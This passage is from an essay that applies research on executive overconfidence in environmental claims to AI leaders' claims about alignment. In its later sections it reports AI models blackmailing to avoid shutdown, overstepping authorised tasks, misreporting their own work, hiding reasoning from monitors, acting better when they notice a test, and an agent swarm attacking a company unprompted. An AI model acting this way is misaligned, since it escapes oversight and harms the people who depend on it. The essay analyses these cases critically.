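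The risk that a company's writers created the link between overconfidence and optimistic claims is most serious for Su and Sauerwald, because their outcome depends on optimistic tone. If they measured overconfidence from stock options, the writers can't have created the link directly. If they measured it from company text or from press coverage, which often echoes company statements, part of the link may exist because the same writers influenced both measures.

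*Managerial overconfidence, corporate social responsibility activities, and financial constraints* uses text to measure overconfidence but not CSR, and a cheerful writing style alone wouldn't make a company do less CSR. But if someone used the same measure to study the tone of environmental reports, a cheerful style could raise both scores. Hofmann and Zacherl use text for both measures, although counting tweets is safer than scoring how positive they are. A larger worry with their study is that the same staff may draft the letters and post the tweets, in which case the results would describe the habits of a department.

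Option-based measures don't completely avoid the problem, because a rising share price inflates them and can also put the people who write the reports in a good mood.

### How much depends on who is in charge

Even a perfect measure of Pickard's beliefs wouldn't show that they affected her company's claims, because the company might have made the same claims under anybody. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) tried to work out how much of a company's CSR record depends on its chief executive in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, using ratings of 819 US companies under 1,199 chief executives from 1993 to 2015.

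The study used variance decomposition, which divides the spread in companies' scores among possible sources. It first measured how much of the spread the year alone predicted, then added the industry's average score, the company's condition when the chief executive took over, and finally the chief executive's identity. Each factor was credited with the additional spread it predicted.

| Source | Share of the variance in CSR scores |
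|---|---|
| Year | 3.9% |
| Industry | 4.1% |
| Company's condition before the chief executive started | 33.8% |
| Chief executive | 29.8% |
| Unexplained | 28.4% |

A second set of ratings also gave about 30% for the chief executive, and the environmental part of the first set gave 27.7%.

How much of a company's score is attributed to the chief executive depends heavily on the comparison used. Wernicke and colleagues give the example of a company that scores 5 under its first chief executive, 10 under the second and 12 under the third. Their method compares the second with her predecessor and credits her with 5 points. Older methods compare her with the average of all three, which is 9, and credit her with 1. When they applied other methods to the same ratings, the share attributed to the chief executive ranged from 6.8% to 22.3%.

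The lowest figure may be the most relevant to overconfidence. It comes from 48 people who had run more than one company, and it includes only the influence they seem to have carried from one to the next. Executives should remain overconfident when they change companies, but they wouldn't bring along a good relationship with a particular board. But the sample is small, and executives whom two companies have wanted to hire may not be typical.

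If these shares reflect real influence, replacing an average chief executive with one who is a standard deviation better would raise the company's score by the square root of the true share, which is about 0.55 standard deviations for a share of 30% and 0.26 for 6.8%. Either effect would matter more than most of those researchers have found for age or tenure.

However, the decomposition doesn't identify which of the executive's characteristics is responsible. Pickard's confidence, her age and a childhood beside a polluted river would all count towards the same 30%. That figure also includes the effect of anything else that changed when she arrived. If her company's score had been rising for a decade because customers wanted cleaner cement, it would be higher during her tenure than before, and the method would attribute some of the difference to her. A CSR rating also measures conduct and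 disclosure, not whether claims are overstated, so the chief executive's share of the variation in overstated claims could be larger or smaller.

### Boards that hire confident people

A board may choose a confident chief executive because it has already decided on a bold change of strategy. *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014) found that overconfident senior executives were more likely to be promoted to CEO. Mature, low-risk companies that were candidates for a change of strategy tended to appoint them, and benefited from doing so. A cement company with old kilns and a new climate plan could well fit that description, and its plan would then predate the confident executive who announces it.

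Dismissals also affect which executives researchers observe. Malmendier and Tate cite a study by Campbell and others in which boards were more likely to force out chief executives with relatively low or high optimism than those with moderate optimism. If executives who make the most reckless promises lose their jobs early, they will contribute few years of data, and the overconfident executives who remain will look more reliable than overconfident executives generally are.

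Wernicke and colleagues offer some evidence against selection, citing several studies that found no sign that companies with scandals or weak CSR records chose particular types of chief executive. But a company with a good record and an ambitious plan might still choose a particular type.

### What each research design rules out

The studies of overconfidence, horizon and tenure use a handful of designs, and each removes some rival explanations while leaving others.

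| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Differences that researchers measured, such as size | Differences that nobody measured |
| Comparing each company with itself (firm fixed effects) | Lasting differences between companies | A new strategy that arrives with the new executive |
| Instruments | Both, if the instrument affects claims only through the executive | Whether that condition holds |
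| Departures through death, illness or retirement | A board that removes the executive in order to change course | The board's choice of successor |

Firm fixed effects can greatly shrink a result, as they did in Das and Saha's study of emissions. But when a study gives each chief executive a permanent label, such as overconfident or not, firm fixed effects compare one of a company's chief executives with another. The result then depends on successions, which are also when boards change strategy.

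A good instrument for overconfidence is hard to find. Malmendier and Tate suggest that long stock market booms may make executives overconfident, so a researcher might use each executive's exposure to booms and crashes as an instrument. But that exposure depends on birth year, so it would also reflect differences in attitude between generations.

Researchers can also keep the executive constant and study how she responds to an outside shock. Malmendier and Tate used the credit squeeze of 2007 to test whether overconfident executives' investment depended more on the cost of borrowing. Between 2011 and 2019, the list of toxic chemicals that US companies must report grew, and *Strategic Environmental Deception* found more deceptive wording at companies that had to report the additions. Researchers could check whether the increase was larger under overconfident chief executives. They would still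 have to rule out that these executives tend to work for companies that would have responded evasively anyway.

Wernicke and colleagues went furthest towards ruling out the possibility that boards change their leader and their policy together. They repeated their analysis on 359 successions that followed a death, a health problem or a natural retirement. They counted a retirement as natural if the chief executive left between the ages of 63 and 71 while the company's return on assets was above the median. The chief executive's share fell only slightly, to 26.9%. But when a retirement is planned, the board has plenty of time to pick a successor who suits its plans.

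### The study that would settle it

Ideally, researchers would study companies where an overconfident chief executive unexpectedly replaced a cautious one. Sudden deaths are best because their timing is unrelated to the company's climate plans. Compulsory retirements are second best because the board can prepare for them, though it can't choose the date. To limit the board's choice of successor, researchers could use only deputies whom the company had named as next in line well before the vacancy, and measure their confidence from their own stock options or forecasts at that time.

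The study should measure the share of a company's checkable environmental claims that verified emissions data later contradict. The comparison group would be companies in the same industry that lost a cautious chief executive to sudden death and promoted another cautious one. If the share rose from 20% to 35% after an overconfident deputy took over, and from 20% to 25% in the comparison group, the estimated effect of overconfidence would be 10 percentage points. The communications staff would normally stay on after a sudden death, so a prompt change in the claims would be hard to attribute to them. If the new chief executives had also given researchers confidential forecasts, the same study could separate error from deception.

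The closest test found, by Wernicke and colleagues, uses suitable departures but measures CSR ratings rather than overstated claims, and doesn't measure confidence. Its 359 successions give an idea of the sample size needed. If 40% of chief executives are overconfident, as in Malmendier and Tate's recent data, and successors are overconfident at the same rate, about 86 of the successions would go from cautious to overconfident and 129 from cautious to cautious. If the change in the contradicted share typically varies by 30 percentage points from company to company, researchers could detect only effects of about 8 points or more. Sudden deaths alone would give them far fewer cases, so they would probably have to combine data from several countries.

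## Whether the findings apply to AI leaders who say alignment will be solved

In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a plan to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, and a superintelligent system would be much smarter than any human. This was a future-dated claim, like Joan Pickard's promise of net zero by 2050.

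The studies of CEO overconfidence, career horizon and tenure in environmental claims did not test their findings on AI executives, so applying them to alignment is an argument by analogy. If claims about alignment resemble environmental claims closely enough, the findings might help outsiders decide which AI leaders to believe.

### A four-year goal

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the new team's leaders, wrote OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They begin by saying that the team will solve the problem within four years, by July 2027. Later, they narrow the goal to solving "the core technical challenges". They call this goal "incredibly ambitious" and admit that they might fail, but say they are optimistic.

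A footnote defines success as the team convincing other researchers in machine learning and AI safety that it has solved the problem. This standard is stricter than letting a company judge its own work, but it doesn't specify which researchers must agree, or how many.

OpenAI also pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over the four years. Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Because the pledge excludes computing power secured later, OpenAI could keep it while alignment's share of the total shrank as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and has 1,000 by 2027. The pledge would cover 20 units, or 2% of the later total.

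OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Sutskever and Leike both left the company. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", The Blaze reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

Part of the plan survived the team, and disbanding it didn't in itself mean that OpenAI had missed its goal. Leike and Sutskever had wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and use it to align more powerful systems. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who now has Sutskever's old job as chief scientist, still gives top priority to building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment. His essay doesn't mention the 2027 deadline, and he believes that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer. He wrote that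 ten months before the deadline, so OpenAI would need rapid progress to meet its goal on time.

### Claims of success, goals, pledges and confidence

AI leaders' claims of present success are narrower than the 2023 goal. Leike, now at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that one kind of bad behaviour, which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, fell to "essentially 0" in Anthropic's tests from September 2025. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both compare current models with earlier ones, and neither claims to know how to align a superintelligence.

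Some of the boldest reassurances about alignment come from people outside the large AI companies. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

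Dated goals are rarer, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, set one in April 2025 for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* says that the company aims for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Much work remained. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

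In a conditional pledge, a company commits to what it will do if things go badly. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models, Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Pachocki has pledged that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed".

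In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, while the old one depended on the company's safeguards, which outsiders could at least examine. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or why he would notice if he were wrong.

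| Date | Statement | Kind | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI aims to solve the core challenges in four years | Dated goal | Whether other researchers agree by July 2027 |
| April 2025 | Amodei aims for interpretability that detects most problems by 2027 | Dated goal | Little, unless Anthropic defines "most" |
| January 2026 | Leike reports almost no blackmail and similar behaviour in tests | Present success | Results of the same tests on released models |
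| January 2026 | Leike thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable" | Confidence | Nothing directly |
| September 2026 | Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | Present success | Independent tests of both models |
| September 2026 | Pachocki says OpenAI will hold back scaling as needed | Conditional pledge | Whether it slows down, but hardly whether it needed to |
| November 2026 | Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely | Confidence | Nothing directly |
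| November 2026 | Amodei would stop if he believed otherwise | Conditional pledge | Whether Anthropic stops, but not what he believes |

### Statements of doubt

The same people have also published serious doubts. Pachocki calls for "extreme caution" and worries that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. One of his reasons is that OpenAI's main method of checking its models, monitoring the reasoning they write out before they act, is becoming less reliable. OpenAI tries to reward models for their results without judging their reasoning, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But Pachocki reports that models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversations that OpenAI does have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

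A few days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He had thought the 2023 calls to slow down made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with some independence) attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

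Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

OpenAI also acted on its doubts. On September 28, 2026, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Three weeks before the announcement, Pachocki had described GPT-6 Astra as a clear improvement on the model before it. A company can therefore make progress on alignment with one model and lose some of it with the next, so extrapolating from a run of good results is risky.

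OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it will use the same base model for future versions, look for the cause of the problems and train for better behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

### Judging overconfidence without stock options

Researchers can't easily use the option-based measure on these leaders, because it requires public records of an executive's options. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies when Pachocki and Amodei wrote their September essays. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft of the document needed to sell shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A listing would eventually produce the records, but researchers might need to wait years more to apply the Longholder test. Founders may also have most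 of their wealth in ordinary shares, which the measure ignores.

Tone is a poor substitute measure of overconfidence. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he felt researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", and in a September 2026 essay he asked the whole industry to slow down. A program that counted optimistic words might well classify him as overconfident based on the first essay and worried based on the second.

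A better method would be to compare dated forecasts with outcomes, as Clemens Otto did with companies' earnings forecasts. But AI leaders seldom make forecasts that can be proved wrong. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it doesn't, that won't prove him wrong, because he said only that it could. He worded his warning about the swarm the same way, so it would be just as hard to disprove.

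A goal can be missed, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely it is to be met. Suppose a chief executive sets ten separate goals and correctly thinks she has a 60% chance of meeting each. She should miss about four. She would miss eight or more only about 1% of the time, so if she did, it would be reasonable to suspect that her real chances were lower than she thought. With only two goals, she would miss both 16% of the time through bad luck alone. The record above contains two dated goals, set by different people at different companies, and neither deadline has passed.

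If Anthropic misses its 2027 goal, that won't show that Amodei was overconfident, because in the same essay he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). A reader can treat 2027 as an aspiration and the later dates as his forecast. Similarly, if Pickard announced a target of 25% and told investors in the same speech that she expected 17%, they would have little reason to accuse her of hiding the difference.

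Leike says he has also been too pessimistic. In 2025 he was nervous enough about deceptive and cheating models to write a memo to his colleagues at Anthropic. By January 2026 he thought the memo hadn't aged well, because simple changes to training had worked better than he expected. But the attack on Hugging Face came six months later, and Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, so the concerns in the memo may have been more justified than Leike thought in January.

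Internal documents give some idea of what people at these companies privately believe. An Anthropic researcher first wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* for colleagues and published an adapted version about a month later. It describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but treats the larger problem as unsolved, much as Leike does in public. This is some evidence that Anthropic's alignment researchers mean what they publish, although their chief executive may not share their views.

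A more direct test would copy the survey in which entrepreneurs rated their own chance of success far above that of businesses like theirs. It would ask each AI leader how likely his own company would be to build a superintelligence safely, and how likely a typical competitor would be to do so. Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, according to Transformer, but that estimate covers the whole world and doesn't show whether he thinks Anthropic would do better than its rivals, or by how much.

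### Dates that fall within a career

Career horizon is much less useful here than for net zero. Amodei and Altman are both in their forties, so if they retire at 65, each has more than twenty years left. Their companies' goals fall due in 2027, so unlike Pickard, neither can count on having retired before anyone checks the results.

People also leave for other reasons. In the toy model, an executive with a 15% chance of leaving each year has a 52% chance of still being in the job after four years. OpenAI's goal had a four-year deadline, and both people who wrote it had left within a year. A founder is probably harder to remove. With a 5% chance of leaving each year (an invented figure), he has an 81% chance of still being there after four years. His expected penalty for an empty promise is 24.4 points, compared with 15.7 for the other executive. On this reasoning, outsiders should trust a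 four-year goal more if a founder, rather than a head of research, will have to answer for it.

Leike publicly criticized OpenAI when he left, which drew attention to the team's troubles three years before anyone could have judged whether the team had met its goal.

Alignment also differs from net zero in how much failure could affect the leader personally. If Pickard's company misses its target, the extra warming will hardly affect her, but an AI leader who bluffs about alignment may be caught up in the resulting disaster well before he retires. Someone who really thinks there is a 25% chance of things going very badly has a strong reason to want the problem solved. That reason is weaker if he expects a competitor to build the same system anyway, since his own honesty would then do less to prevent the disaster. The personal risk also doesn't correct a sincere mistake, because an overconfident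 leader doesn't expect a disaster.

### Founders have no predecessors

Research on tenure compares new chief executives with long-serving ones, and many AI leaders are founders, who don't fit the comparison well. Amodei has run Anthropic since it was founded. As he gained experience, the company also hired thousands of people and built far more powerful models. Nobody could tell from Anthropic's history alone whether a change in its claims came from his years in the job or from the changes in the company.

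Comparing one chief executive with the next, as Wernicke and colleagues did, doesn't work either, because a founder who still runs the company has no predecessor or successor.

The two accounts of tenure also apply differently when the chief executive is a founder. Unlike a newcomer such as Pickard, a founder doesn't have to justify his appointment, but he may have to persuade investors to fund a young company with enormous costs, which could keep him keen to announce progress for many years. The entrenchment account may fit better, since founders often have a lot of power, but the studies that linked power to less reliable claims covered mostly ordinary listed companies.

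Leike, Sutskever and Pachocki, who made several of the statements about alignment, are scientists rather than chief executives. Upper echelons theory covers senior managers generally, but a measure of Altman's confidence would reveal little about a goal that two of his researchers wrote.

### No tonnes to count

An auditor can check Pickard's emissions in tonnes, but alignment has no such unit. Leike's best overall measure is automated auditing, which uses three AI models:

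1. Researchers give an auditing model a situation to explore, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web.
2. The auditing model tries to get the model under test to misbehave.
3. A third model reads the exchange and judges how badly the tested model behaved.

Leike calls this measure very imperfect. Anyone used to checking emissions would worry that the company that trains the model also designs the test and uses the results to decide what to fix. It is as if Pickard's company built its own emissions meter and adjusted the kilns until the reading fell. The adjustments could make the kilns cleaner, but they could also lower the reading without reducing emissions. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and they may behave better when they can. Anthropic found that one set of training data made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice. After the company removed the data, the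 model noticed less often and also behaved better. Leike concludes that this awareness explains little of the recent progress, though he doesn't claim to know whether the same is true of other companies' models.

These tests work because people can still understand what the models do. Leike expects models to become too capable for researchers to follow their actions, and Pachocki already sees monitoring becoming less reliable. Carbon accounting tends to improve as a deadline approaches, because companies install more meters and auditors gain experience. Outsiders, by contrast, may be least able to check a claim about alignment when it matters most.

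Better behaviour also doesn't necessarily mean less risk. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Similarly, a cement company's total emissions can rise while its emissions per tonne fall, if its output grows fast enough. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of every 10,000 tasks and its successor in only 1. An executive could truthfully report that the rate of misbehaviour had halved. But if people give the successor ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many cases of misbehaviour, and each could do more damage because the model is more capable.

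A goal is easier to drop when there is no agreed way to measure it, and nearly a third of the emissions targets for 2020 disappeared even though companies could measure their emissions. OpenAI could let July 2027 pass without comment, or say that it solved some of the core challenges and had always expected the rest to take longer. The footnote about convincing other researchers makes the second option harder, provided people remember it.

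Some promises about safety are easier to check than claims about superintelligence, which nobody can test yet. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies weren't giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

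### When a warning is also an advertisement

In studies of greenwashing, an executive who admits bad news usually speaks against her company's interest. Pickard gains little by telling investors that her kilns are dirtier than they thought. But an AI leader who warns investors that his product may soon be dangerously powerful is also telling them that it is powerful. The same week Pachocki asked for caution, OpenAI said its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

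A warning may also help a company by encouraging rules that its competitors would find harder to meet, or by making it look more responsible than they do. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale, while others thought it asked for far too little. Quartz had called an earlier essay by Amodei partly "a positioning statement". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI, agrees with OpenAI about the dangers. But he thinks people may take the company's warnings for self-interested hype unless it discloses more of its reasons, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led people to accuse it of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour.

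A warning can be true even if the company giving it has a motive for doing so. Pachocki explains in some detail why OpenAI's monitoring is getting worse, and a company that wanted only to impress customers could have left that out.

Warnings can also create legal risk for the executives who make them. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Engadget reports that Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if Altman meant what he said about slowing down. Executives who expect lawyers to quote them will be more careful about what they admit, so a legal penalty for candour could leave the public with more reassurance and less information.

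When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a product it had planned to add to ChatGPT, though it kept the base model. That decision is better evidence of real doubt than Altman's agreement with Amodei, because a company can publish an essay without giving up much. Commercial reasons could still have played a part, since customers would also dislike a model that misreports its own work.

### How far the analogy goes

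The analogy is most convincing for sincere overconfidence. Malmendier and Tate's three conditions for overrating oneself fit the founders of AI companies at least as well as they fit Pickard. The founders chose the project, their wealth and reputations depend on it, and nobody knows how well an average company would do at aligning a superintelligence, since no company has built one. A founder could sincerely believe an optimistic forecast and still be wrong, and without an agreed measure he might not find out for years.

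Overconfidence would also weaken a pledge to stop. Suppose a chief executive pledges to stop if she thinks the chance of building AI safely has fallen below 80%, but she overestimates this chance by a quarter (Δ = 0.25). When the realistic chance is 70%, she estimates it at 70 × 1.25 = 87.5% and carries on. She stops only once the realistic chance falls below 64%. Between 64% and 80%, she carries on without breaking her pledge, even though it was meant to stop her. Embedded evaluators could challenge her forecast, much as Su and Sauerwald's expert directors seem to do, so it matters how much the evaluators are allowed to see.

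However, these leaders' record doesn't look much like greenwashing. Pachocki has said, in almost those words, that no AI company knows how to solve alignment, whereas Pickard never told investors that no cement company knew how to reach net zero. Leike titled an optimistic post *Alignment is not solved*, and OpenAI said in 2023 that it might not meet its goal. These leaders are also young enough to face the results, and the findings on horizon and tenure have little bearing on founders with two-year deadlines.

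The evidence is mixed even for environmental claims, partly because industries differ, and AI is less like cement than oil is. There are also only a handful of leading AI companies, and most have had only one chief executive during the relevant period. Even with perfect measures of confidence, a regression on so few people couldn't separate the leader's effect from the company's.

Researchers could still start collecting evidence by listing every dated claim about alignment that the leading companies have made, including modest ones, and asking independent forecasters to estimate the chance that each will be met by its deadline. If one company's leaders kept missing goals they had rated as likely, and met fewer goals than the forecasters expected, that would be better evidence of overconfidence than word counts. OpenAI's goal for July 2027 could be one of the first entries.
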